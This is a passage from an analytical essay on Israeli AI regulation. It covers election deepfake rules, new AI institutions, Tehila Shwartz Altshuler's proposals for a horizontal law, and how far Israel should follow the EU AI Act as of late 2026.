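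The case supports her point about speed. The image had spread in minutes, but two weeks passed between the rulings on the two petitions. An order that slow would be useless in the last days of a campaign.

### The labelling law

Shwartz Altshuler was too pessimistic about legislation. By June the Knesset was considering a bill that included a duty to label, and she and three IDI colleagues, Guy Lurie, Assaf Shapira and Noa Geshen, supported the duty in an opinion dated 21 June 2026. They cited a study in which people told synthetic images from real ones only 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. They acknowledged research suggesting that labels do not make AI-written messages less persuasive, but argued that labels were still worthwhile because voters are entitled to know what they are looking at.

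Their main criticism was that the bill was too broad and vague. It covered content made by "digital means", which they said could include a simple word-processor document. This was a little unfair, because the bill applied only to sounds and images that might pass for original recordings. They proposed limiting the duty to content that an AI system had created or materially changed. But this would have recreated the problem in the Bennett case, where the petitioners had no proof that AI was involved.

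The broader wording remained. *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes the rules that Sohlberg's committee published on 26 July under the amended law. A video must carry a notice throughout, in lettering at least 5% of the screen's height or width, whichever is greater. Anyone who follows the rules is presumed to have met the duty to disclose, though other legal duties still apply.

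Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026), published the same day, reported that Sohlberg had ordered the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, to delete a realistic AI video. It showed a figure resembling Gadi Eisenkot, a political rival, shaking hands with the Palestinian leader Mahmoud Abbas. The video had a caption disclosing the use of AI, but Sohlberg ruled that this did not excuse the deception because Facebook users might well miss the caption.

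These measures did not keep fakes out of the campaign. Globes reported on 19 October that monitors had identified 35 deepfake items a day on three successive days. After the vote, the news site ynet described a report by FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, on AI-generated images, false claims of fraud at polling stations and suspected Iranian interference. These counts do not measure how many items broke the new rules or whether they changed any votes, but they show the limits of orders addressed to Israeli parties, which an anonymous operator abroad can ignore.

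Chatbots are another gap in oversight. *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026) cites a survey by Israel's internet association in which a quarter of Israelis said they were considering or intending to use chatbots to decide how to vote. Labeling a party's videos does not address slanted answers from chatbots. Shwartz Altshuler and her colleagues had told the Knesset that biased chatbots and the use of sensitive personal data to persuade voters needed separate regulation.

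Both sides of the wider dispute can cite the election. An existing authority applied an old law to a new technology, much as the ministry had hoped sectoral regulators would. But it could do so because section 13 was binding and Sohlberg had the power to enforce it, and the Knesset still found it necessary to add a statute.

### New institutions

Outside elections, the main institutional changes concerned who leads AI policy. The State Comptroller found in 2024 that no government body had overall responsibility for a national AI programme. By the end of 2023 the government had committed only about 40% of the first-phase budget, and only 11% of the supercomputing portion. In an international index of governments' AI strategy and digital capabilities, Israel had fallen from 35th to 68th in three years.

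The audit did cover rights, warning that the lack of regulation created risks and calling for humans to remain central to decisions. But most of its findings were about money, computing power, researchers and Israel's place in the rankings, and a government could address nearly all of them without giving anyone new powers to supervise AI.

The government's response followed that emphasis. A committee under Jacob Nagel, a former acting national security adviser, worked on recommendations for a national effort, and in September 2025 the cabinet approved the National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. The directorate gives AI strategy the central coordinator that the Comptroller had found missing. But a mandate to coordinate strategy does not confer the powers needed for the kind of oversight the four authors wanted, such as the power to inspect a welfare office's model, hear a claimant's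 complaint or stop the police from using a banned system.

Its location in the prime minister's office also does little to address their concerns about independence. The Shin Bet answers to the prime minister, so a coordinator there is poorly placed to question a security exemption. The office would be even less suited to overseeing elections, because the prime minister led the party that posted the fabricated image.

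## What she proposes and how far Israel should follow Europe

In their 2022 opinion, Shwartz Altshuler and her co-authors listed duties that a horizontal law could impose, but they never drafted a bill. She later worked out some of the mechanisms in a book with Cahane and a purchasing guide with Perl. Several of the ideas came from a European law that was still a draft at the time. Europe has since passed that law and begun to postpone parts of it, so the advice to follow it can now be assessed with hindsight.

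### The duties on the list

The four authors wrote that a horizontal law could, among other things:

- set up a register of the government's AI and automated decision systems, whatever their level of risk;
- oblige those who run systems that make decisions about consumers to set out how the systems reach them;
- require explicit compliance with human-rights treaties and laws;
- make chatbots and similar systems identify themselves as machines to the people they deal with;
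- require a notice on every published image, video or text that AI produced;
- ban certain uses outright.

Of these proposals, the register probably does the most good for the effort it requires. A welfare claimant's lawyer could at least learn from a public list that a model exists. Ministries would have to register their spam filters too, which is a nuisance, but no official could keep a system off the list by calling it harmless.

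The labelling duty is too wide. Taken literally, it covers a shop's product descriptions, and readers who see a notice on everything will soon ignore it. She later found a similar fault in the Knesset's bill on election content. The final EU law requires a label on AI-written text only when the text informs the public on matters of public interest and nobody has taken editorial responsibility for it.

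The four authors also wanted to define which uses of AI need a person's involvement, especially where a decision can seriously affect someone's life. That person might approve the algorithm's decision beforehand or hear an appeal afterwards. The authors cited the EU's data protection regulation and a Canadian government directive as models. An official who sees two hundred recommendations a day will end up approving nearly all of them, and an appeal helps only those who complain. So a careful legislator would want both kinds of review for a decision to stop someone's benefits.

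They would have banned at least everything on the EU draft's list, including social scoring, which rates how far a person can be trusted. They were stricter than the draft about real-time biometric identification. The draft let police use it to look for suspects in serious crimes, whereas they would have made exceptions only for national security.

However, the draft did not ban emotion recognition, the four authors' own example of a technology that was not ready. If Israel had copied the draft's bans in 2022, they would not have covered it. The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons.

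They asked the Justice Ministry to lead a review of four existing laws, on copyright, privacy, evidence and government procurement, with deadlines for the amendments, so that not everything would have to wait for a new statute. They wanted the copyright law to settle who owns a work made with AI, and the revised laws to deal with the data that government software collects. They gave no example for the law of evidence, though fabricated recordings are an obvious one.

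The Justice Ministry had already begun to address copyright. On 18 December 2022, six days before the four filed their opinion, it published its view that Israeli law generally permits companies to train AI on protected works. It left open who owns what the systems produce. This suggests that guidance can settle some questions faster than a statute can, although a court need not accept the ministry's reading.

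### Examining a system, from its data to its use

The four authors complained that the draft policy had no method for finding ethical risks. They proposed examining data collection, training and later stages of a product's life separately, because different things go wrong at each one. At the data stage, the state should ask why a company is collecting the information, whether one company should hold so much of it and which uses to allow. When a developer builds the model into a customer's product, somebody has to check that it meets Israeli contract and consumer law.

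Their hardest question was whether an Israeli company may use a model trained on records from China's social scoring programmes, which Israeli principles would not allow anyone to collect. They compared this to a criminal court deciding whether to admit intelligence that a foreign state obtained by torture, but did not answer it. A ban on such models would be very hard to enforce. Israel is likely to depend on foundation models from other countries, as Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler acknowledged in 2024, and an Israeli customer can seldom inspect the data used to train them.

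In *Human, Machine, State*, Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler (2023) added a way of judging how dangerous a system is. An assessor first asks whom the system could hurt, and how badly, if it does the job its designers intended. The assessor then asks how closely the system's results stay within that job and what harm it could do outside it. The assessor uses both answers to decide on the rules for training, deployment, documentation, auditing and security.

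For example, a company might use a tool that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with those of employees who did well. On the first look, the tool's intended purpose is risky because a low rank can deprive someone of a livelihood. If the company mostly promoted men in the past, the tool may also learn to rank men higher. On the second look, the assessor asks what else the tool might do. A manager could use the scores to choose whom to dismiss, although nobody tested the tool for that. The tool might also infer from a gap in a CV that an applicant has been ill or had a child.

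If early tests show that the tool marks women down, the developer must decide whether to keep training it and with what data. An employer might use it to find more candidates to interview, but not to reject anyone without human review. The developer should record where the CVs came from and which tests it ran, so that an auditor can trace a bad decision later. It should also protect the applicants' data from theft.

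The checks have to continue after launch because a learning system, unlike a medicine, can change as people use it and feed their choices back into it. If recruiters hire the candidates a tool ranks highest, and the tool then learns from those hires, a small initial bias can grow.

The second assessment is the more useful part of the model, because a developer who tests only the intended use will miss cases like the manager with the list of dismissals. But it does not give regulators a limit for acceptable error, so someone still has to decide whether a tool that wrongly rejects slightly more women than men may be sold.

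Coglianese and Crum (2025) support putting this kind of duty on companies. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, they argue that flexible rules requiring firms to manage their own risks will suit AI better than prescriptive ones. They compare such rules to a leash, which protects others only while a person holds it firmly, so this approach also needs human oversight. The approach fits the hiring tool well, but not emotion recognition, whose basic premise is in doubt.

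Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler also advised against rules aimed at specific technologies, because such rules soon become obsolete. This advice is hard to reconcile with a ban on real-time facial recognition. A ban on identifying people in a crowd without their knowledge, whatever the technology, would serve both aims better.

### Who would apply the rules

The 2022 opinion did not say who would enforce the new law. The 2023 book recommended an AI regulator, which would start as a unit within Israel's existing Regulatory Authority. The new body would guide the sectoral regulators, oversee products that have no sectoral regulator, comment on government tenders and give its views to the Knesset and the courts. The government could fund it by an ordinary decision, before any AI law passed.

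The proposal would fill the gap illustrated by the hiring tool. It would do less to resolve contradictions between regulators, because Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler gave their proposed regulator powers to instruct and advise but did not say who would prevail in a dispute. The Tachlith Institute and the Federmann Center had asked for an authority that could bind the other regulators.

Under the book's proposal, regulators would publish guidelines, run sandboxes and learn from companies' responses until the law was in place. Apart from the separate regulator and the immediate amendments, this is close to the ministry's plan. The main difference is that companies would know to expect a law resembling the guidelines.

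Shwartz Altshuler and Perl (2024), in *A Guide for the Adoption of New Technologies by Local Government*, set out a procedure that public bodies could adopt on their own. When an authority buys a system, it fills in a questionnaire on risk and disruption and, if the answers are worrying, convenes a forum to assess the effects. Before switching the system on, it checks the written procedures and compares performance with what the supplier promised. On a date fixed in advance, it checks again for faults and unexpected effects.

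They based this on three failures: an American system for rating teachers, the Israeli police's use of Pegasus spyware, and an AI system that picked out suspected drug smugglers for body searches at Ben Gurion Airport. They found no corruption in any of the three cases. Officials had skipped the checks because they treated a new power as an upgrade of an old tool. Their example of success was the introduction of facial recognition in the Netherlands. This fits a little awkwardly with the call to ban real-time facial recognition, but it shows that they judged the technology by how a public body uses it.

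### The "backyard" warning

The 2022 opinion's main argument for following Europe was that Israel might otherwise become a "backyard" where companies develop or test technologies that other countries forbid. The four authors wrote that lower standards might well encourage innovation, but not necessarily the kind Israel should want. They asked for Israeli law to be in harmony with foreign law, though not necessarily identical to it. Exporters have to meet foreign standards anyway, so lower standards in Israel would leave Israelis with weaker protection.

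They cited a 2022 paper by Yom-Tov and Ofran in *Frontiers in Medicine* as evidence that this had already happened with privacy. The paper linked data protection laws in the European Union and California to clinical trials moving to countries with fewer such protections. The opinion gives no figures from the paper and does not say whether any of the trials moved to Israel. It also describes the trials as experiments on citizens' private data, although clinical trials test medical treatments.

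The link is suggestive, but it is not enough to show that the laws caused trials to move. California's law took effect in January 2020, weeks before the pandemic disrupted medical research worldwide. A trial that moves may also give patients in its new location a treatment they could not otherwise get. The study makes the warning plausible for privacy laws, but it offers only an analogy for AI rules.

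Two better examples, in a footnote, show that Israel can become a base for products that other countries object to. Israeli companies sold binary options, a form of betting on prices, to investors overseas until the Knesset made the business a crime. Israeli firms are also leaders in offensive cyber tools, and in 2019 a United Nations expert called for a moratorium on trade in them. In the cyber case, though, the problem was permissive licensing rather than missing rules, since those firms need export licences from the Defence Ministry.

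Copying Europe's bans would not stop this kind of trade. The EU Act forbids companies to sell or use the prohibited systems within the Union. An Israeli law with the same wording would stop Israeli police from using such a system, but a company could still build it in Israel and sell it abroad. The four authors spoke of banning development as well as use, which would go further than Europe has.

The other half of the four authors' warning was that Israel would end up in the absurd position of protecting foreigners better than its own citizens. That happened, and the government has since fixed only part of the problem. In May 2023 Israel carried out its 2022 plan for Europeans' data by adopting regulations that gave people extra rights over data from the European Economic Area, including deletion on request in some cases. The European Commission confirmed in January 2024 that Israel's privacy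 protection was adequate, so data could keep flowing. Since January 2025 the regulations have also covered Israelis' data held in the same database as European data, but they still don't cover Israelis' data in purely local databases.

### What compliance costs

Shwartz Altshuler discussed the EU's finished AI Act in CTech's *Man vs. Machine*, published in late July 2024, days before the Act came into force. The Act sorts systems by risk, banning a few, placing heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, and placing few on the rest. She said that the Act gave Europe a clear advantage in setting international standards, and that waiting had done harm with social networks, privacy and cyber security. She accepted that parts of it might be irrelevant within a few years.

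She also conceded that compliance costs were high and "often hinder innovation, especially for small companies". She thought they were worth paying because they level the market, and because most duties fall only on high-risk products and giant companies. The second reason is sound, within limits, but the first is doubtful because a fixed cost is a heavier burden for a firm of fifty people than for Microsoft. Andreas Cleve, who runs the Danish health-AI start-up Corti, estimated that compliance could cost a firm of fifty up to six figures and called it an extra tax on small firms.

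DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, complained that European firms would hire lawyers while the rest of the world hired programmers. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary aide who had worked on the law, called it vague and rushed. Meta and Apple were holding back new AI products from Europe. CTech attributed this to uncertain regulation in general, but Apple had blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Apple brought its AI features to the EU the following spring. Unlike these large companies, an Israeli start-up with most of its customers in Europe cannot absorb such a delay.

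Shwartz Altshuler argues that because Israeli exporters must obey the EU's AI Act anyway, Israel should adopt at least some of it "early and thoughtfully", which would ease the burden on small companies. But an Israeli statute alone does not excuse a company from European paperwork. The statute would help if it came with guidance in Hebrew and local experts, or if Europe agreed to accept Israeli checks, as it already does for the manufacture of medicines. Otherwise, a company that sells only in Israel or America would take on new costs without gaining access to the European market.

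### The "Mumbai and Tel Aviv Effect"

Two months before that interview, Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler had proposed an approach between Europe's comprehensive rules and America's reliance on industry. They named it after the financial capitals of India and Israel, modeling the name on the "Brussels Effect", in which companies worldwide follow EU rules to keep access to the EU market.

They argue that a system Europe rates as medium risk might do more damage in Israel. Israel and India face serious security threats and have tense, divided societies, which makes them easy targets for disinformation. Both countries also depend on foreign models that may work less well in Hebrew or Hindi than in English. The two writers wanted policy that supports good models in local languages and uses competition law to monitor foreign takeovers of promising start-ups.

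The language argument is the strongest. If a chatbot that gives medical advice makes more mistakes in Hebrew, tests in English or French will not reveal them, and European officials have no reason to test in Hebrew.

For enforcement, they suggested "selective beta testing", which meant trying out chosen systems before general release, and "limited liability" for producers and sellers, to give them a reason to examine their own products. They did not say who would choose the systems or whether "limited" meant a cap on damages, and a low cap would give a large company little reason to examine its products closely. They also wanted incentives for companies to follow international standards, such as those of the American institute NIST and the European standards bodies, so that local law could set the priorities and leave the technical detail to the standards.

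Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler saw India as a warning about acting alone. On 1 March 2024 its government told large platforms to get permission before releasing untested AI, then dropped the requirement two weeks later after industry protested. The two concluded that officials should consult more widely before publishing such requirements. A country that borrows a foreign law at least gets one that others have already debated.

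Shwartz Altshuler and Luthra wrote that Israel and India could not let Europe be the "sole decision-maker" on risk categories and bans. This need not contradict the 2022 opinion, which treated Europe's bans as a minimum that Israel could add to. Their priorities are harder to reconcile with it. In 2022 she and her co-authors had singled out real-time biometric identification by police for a ban. In 2024 she and Luthra described real-time facial recognition as a pressing issue in Europe that might not be one in other regions, and ranked election meddling with language models above it for Israel. They did not withdraw the call for a ban, but a parliament with little time will read that ranking as permission to leave the ban aside. Nor did they explain why the technology should matter less in a country whose security services have so much experience of surveillance.

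*Safeguarding in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra, 2026) takes the local approach further. It starts from the ways people get hurt: physically, emotionally, cognitively, financially or as members of a group. It then looks at four groups in Israel (children, ultra-Orthodox Jews, Arab citizens and the elderly) and matches the remedies to each. A warning label that is enough for a confident user may be useless to an elderly man who cannot read the screen. Regulation is one remedy, alongside education, emotional support and better design. The paper still draws on Europe, taking a definition of vulnerability from the EU AI Act and its guidelines.

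### The European law in late 2026

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 50, which requires companies to disclose AI interactions and mark generated content, took effect on 2 August 2026. Even the original timetable left the rules for AI inside regulated products until 2027, so Givoni was wrong to write in *The algorithm has no passport* that the Act was "fully active" in August 2026.

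In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the rules would apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If Israel had copied the whole Act in 2024, it would have had to amend its law or hold its companies to duties that Europe had postponed. Relying on international standards, as Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler proposed, would have run into the same delay.

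The Act affects Israeli exporters wherever they write their code, because it applies where the product is used. Givoni, a consultant on business between Israel and Europe, expects European customers to demand proof of where training data came from and Israeli suppliers to change their habits in response. He attributes these demands to Article 50, although the Act's duties on training data are in other articles. He gives no figures for costs or lost sales. His prediction is reasonable, but it weakens the case for an Israeli law. If customers already force exporters to comply, the law would mainly benefit people in Israel.

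Israel still had no comprehensive AI law in 2025, as a lawyer noted in CTech. One small example of the backyard is software that scores job applicants' enthusiasm from their faces. Employers in Paris may no longer use it, but no Israeli ban stops employers in Tel Aviv from buying it.

Israel could follow a narrower version of her advice by adopting Europe's bans and disclosure duties now. These are already in force in Europe, match much of the 2022 list and are short enough to enact separately. Israel could also add a register of government systems and Hebrew-language testing, but wait to adopt the high-risk rules until Europe has shown that it can apply them.
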